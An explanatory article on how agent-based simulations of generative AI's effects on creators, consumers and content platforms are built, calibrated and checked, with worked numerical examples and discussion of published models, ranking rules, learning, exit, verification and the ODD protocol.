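# Agent-based simulation of AI's market effects: how the models are built, calibrated and tested

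## What is an agent-based market simulation, and why use one to study AI?

An agent-based market simulation is a computer program that simulates individual buyers, sellers and other market participants, each following its own rule for responding to its circumstances. Prices, incomes and market shares result from the participants' dealings with one another rather than from an equation for the whole market, and the researcher records how they change. Economists have used the method to study stock exchanges, housing, labour markets and national economies. Since generative AI made text, images and music very cheap to produce, some have also used it to study what happens to people who make these things for a living.

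Simulation is attractive for studying AI because much of AI's effect on markets has not happened yet, so nobody can measure it, and nobody can observe the same economy without AI for comparison. Researchers can simulate both the future effects and the economy without AI, but it is much harder to determine how closely either simulation resembles the real thing.

### A small market

As an invented example, a market for stock illustrations has 100 illustrators, 1,000 buyers and one platform. Each is an *agent*, meaning a simulated person, firm or AI system with its own state and rule for acting. An illustrator's state might include the quality of her work, her price and last month's sales. Her *decision rule*, which turns what she knows into an action, might be to cut her price by 5% after a month of poor sales and to leave the market after four poor months in a row. Axtell and Farmer's survey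 of the field, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (2025), gives a very similar pricing rule as a typical one. The platform lists works in order of last month's sales. A buyer looks at the works at the top of the list, scores each as taste × quality − price, and buys the one with the highest score if that score is above zero.

For example, two works are for sale. Work A has quality 8 and costs 5, and work B has quality 6 and costs 2. A buyer with taste 1 scores them 3 and 4 and buys B. A buyer with taste 2 scores them 11 and 10 and buys A. An AI-made picture of quality 5 then enters at a price of 0.50. The buyer with taste 2 scores it 9.5 and still buys A, but the buyer with taste 1 scores it 4.5 and buys it instead of B. Choosing AI output in place of human work is called *substitution*. B now sells less, so the platform lists it lower the next month, fewer buyers see it, and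 its sales fall again. If several hundred AI pictures arrive, even buyers who would have preferred B may never scroll down to it. Economists and lawyers call it *market dilution* when the return to each work falls because many competing works have entered the market.

One round of this process is a *period*, here a month. The program carries every agent's new state into the next period and repeats the process, perhaps sixty times. The full sequence is a *run*. Some events, such as which buyers turn up, depend on chance. The program simulates chance with a random-number generator, whose output looks random but is determined by a starting number, the *seed*. Using the same seed and settings reproduces a run exactly. Changing the seed gives a different history of the same market, so researchers make runs with many seeds and report how much the results vary.

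*Parameters* are the numbers the researcher fixes beforehand, such as the 5% or the price of the AI picture. A *structural assumption* is a choice about what the model contains and how its parts interact, such as ranking by sales rather than by buyers' reviews.

### The effect of AI as a subtraction

To estimate what AI does, the researcher runs the market with AI and again without it, leaves everything else alone, and subtracts. The outcome might be illustrators' income, or the number of them still working, or *welfare*, the sum of buyers' and sellers' gains. If $Y_m^{(1)}$ is the outcome of run $m$ with AI and $Y_m^{(0)}$ the outcome without it, the average *simulated effect* over $M$ pairs of runs is

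$$\widehat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(Y_m^{(1)} - Y_m^{(0)}\right).$$

No real market permits this subtraction, since each illustrator lives through only one of the two histories.

The usual way to keep chance the same in a pair of runs with and without AI is to give both the same seed, but this can fail. The generator produces its numbers in a fixed order. If the arrival of AI causes one additional draw, every later event receives a number that belonged to another event, and a buyer who went shopping in one run may stay home in the other for reasons unrelated to AI. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The extra draws needed to "test" its efficacy are enough to change what happens to people afterwards. Averages over many seeds are still reliable, but a comparison of one illustrator's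 outcomes with and without AI is not. The paper's solution is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, so that the order of events no longer matters.

Besides running the simulation, researchers have four other tasks. *Verification* is checking that the program matches its description. *Calibration* is choosing parameter values, by judgement or by fitting the model's output to data. *Validation* is checking that the model represents the real market well enough for a stated purpose. *Sensitivity analysis* is measuring how much the results change when parameters or structural assumptions change.

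### Equilibrium models and statistical studies

Instead of simulations, most economic theory uses *equilibrium models*, which are sets of equations whose solution is a state in which nobody wants to change what they are doing, given what everybody else is doing. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) analyses a market of two creators, a platform and an AI with such a model. It proves, among other results, that the platform's profit rises with the base quality of the AI, at a rate exactly equal to the demand for AI-made content. The proof covers every parameter value that meets its conditions, which no number of simulation runs could do, because runs cover only the values somebody tried.

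To prove results about a market, researchers need a model simple enough to solve. In the basic model of *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), creators choose between making a work by hand, using AI and leaving. The model treats creators and consumers as a continuum rather than as separate individuals, and each creator decides once, without seeing what the others do. In *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024) propose a definition of an agent-based model in which there are many distinct agents and each period's values are computed from earlier ones, so the market does not have to be in equilibrium.

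The two methods can give different results for the stock-illustration market, even with the same costs, tastes and AI. Suppose B's maker can produce a picture for 1, and most of her customers have taste 1. She beats the AI picture at any price below 1.50, so an equilibrium calculation could well keep her in business at a little under that. In the simulation, she starts at 2 and cuts her price by 5% a month, so she needs six cuts to get below 1.50. But her rule is to leave after four bad months, so she is gone before her price is low enough. Which result is right depends on how many bad months real illustrators tolerate before leaving, and neither method can determine that.

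*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses both methods on one market, largely for this reason. Its static equations describe the end state. The least skilled creators leave, those in the middle adopt AI, the most skilled keep working without it, and a gap opens in the range of quality just above the best that AI can produce. Because the theory assumes perfect rationality and continuous adjustment, the paper uses a simulation to study how the market reaches that state, with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. The creators learn by trial and error whether to stay, retrain, adopt AI or leave. The simulated market collapses temporarily and then partly recovers, a path the static equations do not describe.

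Statistical studies start instead with records of what buyers and sellers did. Nothing replaces them for measuring effects that have already happened, but they are less reliable when conditions are new. Farmer and Foley, in *The economy needs agent-based modelling* (2009), wrote that models fitted to past data forecast a few quarters ahead while conditions hold but "fail in the face of great change". Their example is the 1970s, when American policy-makers relied on a historical link between rising prices and rising output. Firms and workers had learned to account for inflation, and the country got both high inflation and high unemployment. How buyers responded to mediocre AI pictures may be just as poor a guide to how they would respond to a market full of good ones.

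Real markets also change in several respects at once. *Creative destruction* (2026) points out that no naturally occurring market varies only whether humans helped make the product. The study instead used an experiment, a market for computer games made with a coding agent. An experiment allows a clean comparison with real people, but on a smaller scale. Production in this one lasted minutes, while ordinary creative work takes weeks.

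AI is still spreading, and a statistical study can only measure the effects that have already occurred. An equilibrium model is easy to apply to new conditions because its agents work out their best response afresh, but its results are only as good as the assumptions that people respond that way and that the market settles. A simulation can follow the market while it is unsettled. But its rules of thumb, like the patterns in a statistical study, come from past behavior, and an illustrator who trimmed her prices in a slow month in 2019 may do something quite different if she thinks her trade is ending.

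### The case for the method

The strongest reasons for simulating anyway have to do with differences between agents, with time, and with feedback. Labour markets show why differences matter. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a 2021 model in which workers look for jobs across a network of occupations. In the model, some occupations with a lower risk of automation end up with more unemployment than riskier ones, because their workers have fewer other occupations to move into. A model with one representative worker could not produce this result because it does not include moves between occupations.

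Time matters because people have to learn. In the 1990s, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute built an artificial stock market. In the special case where they gave the traders a perfect understanding of the dividend process, the price stayed close to its equilibrium value. When the traders had to form their own expectations from experience, the price alternated between calm and turbulent periods, as real share prices do.

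Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) set out to capture feedback in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*. Ten simulated users put factual questions to competing language models and gradually shift towards the ones that answer correctly. Qwen3, the best model on the benchmark, would hold about 29% of the traffic if shares followed benchmark scores. It took 36% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it entered at the midpoint, and 58% when it had been there from the start, against the same six rivals. With ten users, some of that gap may be chance, but the direction makes sense because satisfied users come back and a late entrant has to overcome their habits.

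### The standing complaint

Critics have objected from the start that a modeller can choose the rules freely. Sornette (2014), in *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014) Puzzles, Ising and Agent-Based models*, reports that the Santa Fe market generated new trading strategies faster than is realistic. His more serious, general criticism is that the rules may reflect the modeller's preferences or biases, and that researchers often build a model to illustrate behaviour that the rules already contain.

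Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, gives an unusually frank example from outside the AI literature, a simulated contest between a central planner and a market of firms. The planner won every time, with an average welfare loss of 0.10 against the market's 0.31. A rerun reproduced the main results exactly, so the program worked as intended. But the contest was still no evidence about planning and markets, because the planner could consult the table of what each industry needs from the others and the firms could not. In a representative run, about 41% of sectors also had no firms at all, and the code fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.

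Zhang and Zhang's simulation has a milder form of the same problem. They tuned its parameters so that some human creators would survive and others would not, which means the survival of a few cannot count as a finding.

Defenders of agent-based models have two replies. The first, from Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, is that equilibrium models also contain arbitrary choices, hidden in the functions that agents maximise. That is true, but maximisation still constrains the modeller, because agents' behaviour follows from their preferences once those are specified. The second reply seems better. Modellers can replace some assumptions with records of what people did, then test the rest and drop any that don't improve forecasts.

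### Three uses, and how the field came to rely on data

How much the complaint matters depends on what the model is for. The least demanding use is to demonstrate a mechanism by showing that certain behaviour is enough to produce a certain result. Thomas Schelling's model from around 1970, the best-known agent-based model in economics, does this. He placed two groups of households on a grid and let any household move if it had too few neighbours of its own kind. In a version that Axtell and Farmer reproduce, households are content with three like neighbours out of eight, yet the households still sort themselves into large segregated blocks. The model shows that heavy segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but it doesn't show what caused segregation in any actual city.

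Schelling's households were invented, and for decades most models used invented agents too. An early exception was Guy Orcutt, who began simulating large numbers of distinct households in the late 1950s, an approach governments still use to study taxes. Another was Bergmann, who in 1974 fitted a small simulated economy to American statistics for 1967 to 1970. Models of whole economies became more common after 2000, but most aimed to reproduce broad patterns, such as the few very large firms and many tiny ones found in every economy. One influential family of models, covered in a corrigendum to Axtell and Farmer's survey, dates from 2010 and produces growth, business cycles and crises together. Matching such patterns is a weak test, because a model with many parameters can do it in many ways. Over roughly the past decade, modellers have begun to use real records to set up their agents and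 to match their models to actual monthly or quarterly figures. Some now also use a large language model instead of written rules to make the agents' decisions.

That shift made forecasting possible, a second and far more demanding use. In 2020 a group led by Pichler forecast the fall in British output during the first Covid lockdown before the official figures appeared. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that this forecast was more accurate than those of most public and private forecasters. A model of Austria with one agent for every person and firm has since competed with standard statistical and equilibrium models at predicting the country's economy. The obstacle is giving every agent a starting state that is consistent with the other agents' states and with the published totals. In the illustration market, that would mean knowing each seller's prices and sales on the first day.

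The third use is testing a policy. The level of the outcome matters less than the difference between runs with and without the policy, but the agents must respond correctly to something they have not met before. One group reproduced the Washington, D.C. housing market from 1997 to 2009 and then reran it under other rules. In the reruns, higher interest rates did little to prevent the bubble, while tighter limits on the size of loans relative to house values did much more. Nobody can check these results against real outcomes, because those rules were not in force at the time.

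The Nasdaq stock exchange was able to check an agent-based model's predictions against a real policy change. Around 2000, American regulators ordered it to quote prices in cents instead of eighths and sixteenths of a dollar, and the exchange commissioned a model to predict the effects. The modellers spent most of a year on it and calibrated it with the exchange's private data. Most of their predictions came true after the change. Zhang and Zhang also end with a policy, a tax on the volume of AI output, but they support it only with a mechanism, and no market has yet tried the tax.

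## How are creators, consumers and platforms turned into a working model?

To build a simulated market, a programmer has to decide the order of events in each period and what everybody knows at each point. Two models of AI on a content platform show how much these decisions matter. *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024) simulates human creators, AI creators and consumers on a platform that takes a 10% fee, recommends some works more than others and subsidises human creators. The second model comes from a 2026 paper by Zhang and Zhang, whose first author also wrote the 2024 paper. Most of the worked examples below use the 2026 paper's equations, because the 2024 paper describes most of its simulation's rules in words.

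### Who acts first

Zhang wrote the 2024 simulation in Mesa, a free Python framework. Mesa keeps the list of agents, accepts a random seed, activates the agents each period, removes those that leave and records the results (ter Hoeven, Kwakkel and colleagues, *Mesa 3*, 2025). It has no built-in economics, so the programmer supplies the decision rules and the order in which agents use them.

Mesa's tutorial *Agent Activation* describes the main ways to order agents' actions. Agents can act in a fixed order, in a new random order each period, or simultaneously, with all of them working out their next move from the same information before anyone moves. A programmer can also split the period into stages and let each type of agent act separately. In a content market, all the creators might produce works and set prices, then the platform would rank the works, and then the consumers would shop.

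The order in which agents act can matter a lot. If illustrators change their prices one at a time, the last can undercut everyone else's new price, and a fixed order gives the same illustrator that advantage every month. In other models the order makes no difference. The Mesa tutorial has 50 agents hand coins to each other at random for 100 rounds and measures inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything. The average coefficient was 0.618 with a fixed order and 0.613 with a random one, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs.

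### Production and pricing

In the 2026 equations, a creator can make a work by hand or with AI. If $q$ is the quality of the work, the two costs are

$$C_H(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma q^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_A(q) = c_A q + \kappa \quad\text{for } q \le \bar q_A .$$

The cost of working by hand, $C_H$, rises faster and faster with quality, at a rate that depends on $\gamma$. The cost of using AI, $C_A$, is a small amount $c_A$ per unit of quality plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for writing prompts and adjusting the model. AI cannot produce work of quality above $\bar q_A$, however much a creator spends. A creator's skill determines the quality of her handmade work but does not affect what she can produce with AI.

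The paper sets $c_A$ to 0.05, $\kappa$ to 0.10 and the quality limit to 0.65. If we set $\gamma$ to 1 for illustration, a picture of quality 0.3 costs 0.045 to make by hand and 0.115 with AI, because the fixed cost of using AI outweighs the saving. At quality 0.6, AI is cheaper, at 0.13 compared with 0.18 by hand. Pictures of quality above 0.65 can only be made by hand.

This is why a gap opens just above the AI's limit. A picture of quality 0.70 would cost a creator 0.245 to make by hand, while one of quality 0.65 made with AI costs about 0.13. The extra 0.05 of quality costs her 0.11, and few buyers value such a small improvement that highly. She is better off using AI or, if she can, making a picture of much higher quality.

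Zhang's 2024 equations instead assume that AI supplies unlimited content at any price that covers its cost, which is close to zero. Zhang concludes that supply must exceed demand and that the market may have no equilibrium. In the usual textbook treatment, the market would still have one, because competition would push the price down to the AI's cost and buyers would take as much as they wanted at that price. The simulation avoids this problem because the number of AI creators is limited and set as a parameter.

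Modelers also have to specify how prices are set. In the 2024 simulation, human creators adjust price and quality in response to their costs and the market, so they can make mistakes for many periods. In the static part of the 2026 model, the program searches for equilibrium prices by recalculating until prices stop changing, which rules out such mistakes.

### Ranking

The ranking rule largely determines how concentrated sales and attention become. In Zhang's 2024 equations, a work of quality $q$ receives traffic $T(q) = \theta q^{\beta}$, where $\theta$ only sets the scale. With the same works and audience, a work of quality 1 gets about 1.5 times the traffic of a work of quality 0.65 if $\beta$ is 1, and about 8.6 times as much if $\beta$ is 5.

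Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, isolated the effect of ranking on a simulated social network. All 1,000 users behaved alike, each reacting to or commenting on a post picked at random from a feed of up to 12. The Gini coefficient for creators' exposure was 0.32 when the feed showed the newest posts first and 0.85 when it showed the most popular posts from the whole network. Under the popularity ranking, more than two-thirds of creators never appeared in anyone's feed. Because users chose at random, post quality played no part in this. A post that happened to get early reactions rose in the ranking, which brought it more reactions.

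A third rule, *collaborative filtering*, recommends what users with similar histories have liked, and it produced a coefficient of 0.26. That result may not carry over to real shops. When users like things at random, those with similar histories have little else in common, so the recommendations are spread widely.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, started from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers and periodically retrained the recommender on what their simulated customers bought. With most of the recommenders tested, this feedback led individual customers in the simulation to buy a wider range of products but concentrated total sales on fewer products.

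In the 2026 utility equation, consumers compare human and AI work directly, without a ranked list. The difficulty of finding anything among the AI output lowers every buyer's utility. These simplifications make the equation much easier to solve, but they mean that clutter cannot give one creator an advantage over another.

### Purchase

A consumer in the 2026 model gets this much benefit, or *utility*, from buying a work:

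$$U = \theta q - p - \beta \ln(1 + \eta D).$$

The first part is the score from the stock-illustration example, taste ($\theta$) × quality ($q$) − price ($p$). The last term is a congestion penalty, which grows with the amount of AI content, $D$. The consumer's sensitivity to clutter is $\beta$, and $\eta$ sets the scale on which $D$ counts. She buys the work with the highest score, or takes her *outside option* of buying nothing if no score is above zero.

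In the 2026 paper, for example, human work has quality 1 and a price of 2.00, and AI work has quality 0.65 and a price of 1.10. If there is no congestion penalty, AI work is worth buying when $0.65\theta$ exceeds 1.10, or when $\theta$ is above about 1.69. Human work is the better purchase when the value of its extra quality, $0.35\theta$, exceeds the extra 0.90 in price, or when $\theta$ is above about 2.57. Consumers with $\theta$ between 1.69 and 2.57 therefore buy AI work, those above that range buy human work, and those below it buy nothing.

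Suppose tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 3. Before AI arrives, the third of consumers with $\theta$ above 2.00 buy human work. Afterwards, 14% of consumers buy human work and 29% buy AI work. About two-thirds of the AI's customers have switched from human creators, and the rest bought nothing before.

How much the market grows depends on the outside option, which is what consumers get if they buy nothing. If free entertainment were worth 0.30 to consumers, AI would turn only about 5% of them into new buyers, instead of 10%. If everyone in the model had to buy something, there would be no new buyers, and every AI sale would replace a human creator's sale. Barlacchi and colleagues set the number of items in each customer's basket separately from how attractive the items are. This is reasonable for studying what people buy, but it means their model can't be used to test whether better recommendations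 make people buy more.

The AI's price matters just as much, and the human creators in this example survive partly because it is so high. Zhang and Zhang's theory considers the case where competition drives the price down to cost, but here AI sellers charge 1.10, which is 22 times the AI's cost of 0.05. If AI work sold for 0.05, human work at 2.00 would attract only consumers with $\theta$ above 5.57, and this example has none.

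Consumers who always pick the best option also produce very sharp boundaries. Many modellers soften them with a *softmax* rule, which gives better options a higher probability. Barlacchi and colleagues use one for customers who ignore the recommender. Suppose a consumer with $\theta = 2$ gets a utility of 0.20 from the AI work, 0 from the human work and 0 from buying nothing. Under a strict rule she always buys the AI work. Under a softmax rule with a "temperature" of 0.1, which makes it fairly sensitive to differences in utility, she buys it 79% of the time. At a temperature of 1 she buys it only 38% of the time, so fewer consumers like her buy AI work even though their tastes are the same.

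### Congestion has to be solved for

If $\beta$ is 2, $D$ is 0.354 (the AI's market share in the 2026 paper) and $\eta$ is set to 1 for illustration, the congestion penalty is $2\ln(1.354)$, or about 0.61. With this penalty added, AI work is worth buying only when $\theta$ is above 2.62. But anyone with $\theta$ above 2.61 prefers human work, so nobody buys AI work.

That cannot be the final answer, because if nobody buys AI work, $D$ is zero, the penalty disappears and 29% of consumers want AI work again. The program has to find a share of consumers such that, when they buy AI work, the resulting penalty leaves exactly that share still wanting it. With tastes spread from 0 to 3, that share is about 15%. The penalty is then 0.28, and consumers with tastes between 2.12 and 2.57 buy AI work.

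Repeating the calculation with each new share converges slowly to about 15%. Starting from zero, the shares are 29%, 3%, 26%, 5% and so on, alternating above and below 15% by smaller amounts. Moving only halfway to the newly calculated share each time is much faster. Starting from 35.4%, this gives 17.7%, 15.1% and 15.0%.

Human creators keep 14% of consumers in this solution, the same as without a penalty, because the penalty applies equally to both kinds of work. But total sales fall to 29% of consumers, below the third who bought before AI arrived, so some people who used to buy human work now buy nothing. Whether AI makes this market grow or shrink depends on the size of the penalty, which nobody has measured.

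The swings can also appear in the model's results. If consumers judge congestion by last month's AI sales, each repetition of the calculation represents a month in the simulated market, and AI sales rise and fall several times before they settle. With $\beta$ at 2.5 instead of 2, a market that starts with no AI sales never settles, and the AI's share alternates between 29% and zero. A researcher could easily mistake these swings for a finding about AI, when they come from the assumption that consumers respond to the previous month's sales.

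Zhang and Zhang also describe $D$ in three different ways. They introduce it as the volume of AI content, define it formally as the quantity of firms using AI, and report it as AI's share of the market. If $D$ counts sales, congestion eases as soon as buyers turn away, but if it counts works on offer, congestion lasts until producers withdraw them. The paper also gives some symbols two meanings. Its table of values lists $\eta$ as the speed at which humans adapt, 0.008, but $\eta$ also appears in the utility function, where that value would give a penalty of about 0.006 instead of 0.61.

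In the 2024 equations, overload depends on the quality of content. The utility of content is $\theta \ln q - \tfrac{\delta}{2} q^2$, where $q$ is quality and $\delta$ measures overload, so past a certain point better content makes consumers worse off, however little of it there is. This is hard to defend as a description of information overload, which normally depends on quantity. The 2026 version improves on this by making the penalty depend on AI content instead of quality.

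### Payment

The platform collects the consumer's payment, takes its fee and passes the rest to the creator. The fee in the 2024 model is 10%, so a creator who sells a work for 2.00 receives 1.80. The static part of the 2026 model has a 15% commission, which would leave her 1.70.

A percentage fee can take a larger share of profit from human creators than from AI sellers. Suppose each sale requires a new work, as with commissioned portraits, and that the work costs 1.00 to make by hand or 0.05 with AI. A 10% fee lowers the human creator's profit on a 2.00 sale from 1.00 to 0.80, a fifth, and the AI seller's profit on a 1.10 sale from 1.05 to 0.94, about a tenth. In the 2024 model, subsidies to human creators partly offset such differences.

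If creators can sell copies of one work, the cost of making it is spread over all the sales. A model of stock pictures should therefore use a different payment step from a model of portrait commissions, even if every price is the same.

### Learning

Creators then use what they earned to decide what to do next. In the 2026 simulation, each one keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of how much each action $a$ (staying, retraining, adopting AI or leaving) is worth in the long run and updates it by *Q-learning*, a standard trial-and-error method:

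$$Q_{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(a')\right).$$

The reward $r_t$ is this period's profit. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight she gives to new experience, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight she gives to the future. This $\gamma$ is different from the one in the cost of handmade work. The last term is her current estimate of the value of the best available action.

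As an invented example, a creator values staying at 0.10 and makes a profit of 0.05. Her learning rate is 0.1, her discount factor is 0.9 and her best next action is worth 0.12. Her new estimate is

$$0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times (0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.12) = 0.090 + 0.0158 = 0.1058.$$

The value rises even though the profit of 0.05 is less than the old value of 0.10, because the old value was an estimate of all her future profits. A profit of 0.05 in every period would be worth 0.50.

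At this learning rate, if staying remained her best action and she kept earning 0.05, her estimate would close only 1% of the remaining gap to 0.50 each period. It would take about 69 periods to get halfway, about a third of the simulation's 200. The same delay applies when conditions get worse, so a creator may keep acting on pre-AI market conditions. The length of a simulated transition can therefore depend as much on the learning rate as on anything about AI.

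Creators also have to try actions that look inferior, or they would never find out that conditions had changed. Modellers usually have them choose at random a small fraction of the time. But one of the four actions is leaving. If creators chose at random 5% of the time and could leave that way, 1.25% would leave each period by chance. After 200 periods, only about 8% of the original group would remain, even in a healthy market. Modellers can avoid this by excluding leaving from the random choices, or at least check how many creators leave when there is no AI.

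Consumers can learn too, as the simulated users of language models do in the study by Kim and colleagues.

### Exit and entry

The exit rule most directly affects how many creators remain. In the 2026 simulation, a creator leaves if her accumulated losses use up her savings, or if she expects less from staying than from her own outside option, such as another job. The creator in the learning example would leave if the other job were worth 0.11 to her and stay if it were worth 0.10. Another creator, with savings of 0.30 and losses of 0.05 a period, would run out of money in the seventh period. Doubling her savings would give her six more periods, which could be enough to outlast a temporary slump.

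Other models look at attention instead of money. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another (2024)*, a review, describes a group of models in which creators leave after too little exposure or engagement over some period. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, show how tightly such a rule limits the number of creators. If $U$ users each receive $K$ recommendations and every creator needs an audience of at least $\bar a$, the number who can stay, $n$, must satisfy

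$$n\,\bar a \le U K .$$

If a model has 1,000 users who each receive ten recommendations, and creators need an audience of at least 500 to stay, at most 20 creators can stay. If AI works took 80% of the recommendations, at most four human creators could stay, however good their work was. Halving the minimum audience would double both numbers. A finding that AI eliminates most human creators may therefore reflect little more than the minimum the researcher chose.

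Departures can also cause further departures. Huttenlocher and colleagues give an example with two creators and six users, where each creator needs an audience of three to stay. Two users like only the first creator, three like only the second, and the sixth likes both but prefers the second. If the platform gives everyone their favourite, the first creator gets only two users and leaves. Those two users then find nothing they like and leave too. If the platform instead sends the sixth user to the first creator, everybody stays, and long-run total engagement is 5.5 instead of about 3.9. The ranking that suits users best today loses two of them later, so ranking and exit have to be judged together here.

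The entry of new creators usually gets less attention, although it determines whether a market can recover. Huttenlocher and colleagues' main model has no entry, so its platform can only shrink. Zhang and Zhang list an entry rate of 0.05 but don't define it. If it means 5% of the original 50 creators each period, 500 newcomers arrive over 200 periods. If it means a 5% chance of one newcomer each period, about ten arrive. The same number of survivors would imply a much lower survival rate in the first case.

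### What the 2024 platform model produced

When Zhang's simulation runs these steps together, the market improves and then deteriorates. After AI arrives, the amount of content grows and many human creators leave, while the number of AI creators stays the same. Average quality and prices fall at first and later rise. Consumers' utility rises and then falls, because greater choice helps them until overload sets in. Total revenue and welfare also rise and then fall, while income inequality increases.

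Much of this follows from the model's rules. AI creators produce continuously at low cost, so content accumulates, and consumers' utility falls once there is too much of it. The simulation shows that these rules can produce an early gain followed by a loss, but Zhang describes the results qualitatively, and they do not indicate how large either would be in a real market or how soon the loss would begin.

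Zhang also tested platform policies, first by changing one setting at a time. Higher fees reduced welfare, while subsidies raised it considerably. Stronger recommendation bias helped consumers briefly but later reduced variety and small creators' earnings. Adding AI creators also helped at first but did harm once there were too many. Raising the overload threshold, the amount of content consumers can handle before they suffer, helped both consumers and producers.

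The subsidy result is weaker than it looks because Zhang's definition of welfare does not subtract the cost of the subsidy. The subsidy is treated as free money from outside the market, which is almost certain to raise welfare. The effect of fees has a similar problem. The definition does not count the platform's income separately, so a fee can look like a loss when it is partly a transfer to the platform.

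When Zhang varied fees, recommendation bias and subsidies together, the best combination was a 20% fee, a bias of 0.5 and no subsidy. The fee was twice the original, and subsidies had worked well on their own. According to Zhang, low fees and subsidies give a short-term boost that fades, while balanced recommendations keep small creators in business. That may be right, since policies can interact and their ranking can reverse over a longer period. But an accounting error in the program or a few lucky runs could produce the same reversal.

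## How do modellers check for programming errors and chance results?

A surprising result such as Zhang's on subsidies needs checking for programming errors and for chance. Modellers look for errors first because averaging over more runs does not remove them.

### Tests with known answers

The simplest test runs one rule on its own, with inputs for which the modeller already knows the answer. In the stock-illustration market, the buyer with taste 1 must choose work B over work A. In the 2026 cost equations, an AI picture of quality 0.6 must cost 0.13, and the program must not produce one of quality 0.7. Modellers can rerun hundreds of such tests automatically after every change to the code. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, suggest running each major part of a model separately, under every condition that can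 arise in the full simulation.

The learning rule needs a longer test. If a creator earns 0.05 in every period and staying is always her best action, her estimate of its value must rise towards 0.50. If it settles at 0.05 instead, the programmer has probably left out the term for future profits.

Modellers can test several rules at once by running extreme cases. With no buyers, every creator must eventually run out of savings and leave. With AI sellers whose pictures no buyer can see, human creators must earn exactly what they earn without AI, provided the program ties its random numbers to events. This second case corresponds to the ineffective vaccine in the study by Buffalo and colleagues. If the runs with and without AI differ, the program has a fault, but identical runs do not prove that the random numbers will stay matched once AI affects sales.

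Accounting checks test whether money and goods balance. When a buyer pays 2.00 and the platform keeps 10%, the buyer's balance falls by 2.00, the creator's rises by 1.80 and the platform's rises by 0.20, so the changes add up to zero. The number of works bought must equal the number sold, and the number of creators this month must equal last month's number plus those who entered, minus those who left. The program can run these checks every period and stop at the first failure, which is much easier to trace than a strange result 200 periods later. *Towards A Novel Unified Framework* (Niazi, 2017) proposes an extra layer of agents to carry out checks while the simulation runs.

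Such a check would have drawn attention to the subsidy in Zhang's model, because total money would have grown by exactly the subsidy each period. Recomputing totals from the raw output also catches arithmetic errors, which do reach published results tables. But accounts can balance even when the program pays the wrong creator.

Modellers can also simplify the simulation until they can solve it on paper. Without ranking, learning or congestion, and with tastes spread evenly from 0 to 3, the purchase example gives AI 29.3% of consumers. A simulation with 1,000 consumers and random tastes should therefore average 293 AI sales. Most runs will fall between about 265 and 321 by chance alone, so a single run can't reveal a bug that lowers AI sales by eight. The average of 100 runs can, because it is accurate to within about three sales. The modeller then restores the missing features one at a time.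 The last few usually make the model impossible to solve on paper, and they are often the reason for building a simulation.

### Rebuilding the model from a description

A more demanding check is to have someone else rewrite the program from a written description. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a bug in either program will probably make their results differ, as can a gap in the description.

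This requires a complete description. The standard format is the *ODD protocol* (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which ecologists introduced in 2006 and which modellers in the social sciences now use too. It has seven elements, shown here for the stock-illustration market:

| Element | What the author must describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question, and the real patterns for judging the model | Does cheap AI drive illustrators out? A few sellers earn most of the income |
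| Entities, state variables and scales | The kinds of agent, what varies among them, and the units of time and space | Illustrators with a quality, a price and last month's sales; one period is a month |
| Process overview and scheduling | Who does what, in what order, and when values change | Set prices, rank, buy, pay, leave |
| Design concepts | How the model treats 11 general matters, including learning and chance | Buyers see only the top of the list |
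| Initialization | The state of the market at the start | 100 illustrators and their opening prices |
| Input data | Outside data that drive the model as it runs | A monthly series of AI prices |
| Submodels | Every rule in full, with its equations and parameters | Cut the price by 5% after a poor month |

Grimm and colleagues' motto for authors is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". A proper description under submodels would show, for instance, whether Zhang and Zhang's entry rate of 0.05 brings in 500 newcomers or about ten.

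A typical description under the protocol takes five to ten pages and a complex one more than 30, so authors often put it in a supplement, where reviewers may not read it closely. Even a long prose description can be ambiguous. *VISA* (He, 2026) replaces most of the prose with eight linked tables and 19 rules that a computer can check, such as that the schedule must cover the model's functions. He rebuilt two existing models in another programming language from their tables. He could not reproduce a third, which passed all 19 rules, because it relied on proprietary software and unavailable data. The rules test only for consistency, so a description that passes can still contain a wrong number.

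Researchers can fairly often rebuild simple models from their published descriptions. *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and Calabrese, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers rewrote the descriptions of 18 published models, most of them relatively simple, in ODD format and then programmed them. They reproduced at least one main result for 15 of the models, taking an average of five days each.

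Language models can now write the simulation code. In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models a complete ODD description of a predator-prey model and compared the output of their programs with that of a trusted version. Some programs ran without errors but produced the wrong population patterns. GPT-4.1 was consistently faithful to the description, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well but less reliably. These language models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date. Comparing outputs is still necessary, because even a more capable language model has to guess when the description leaves something out.

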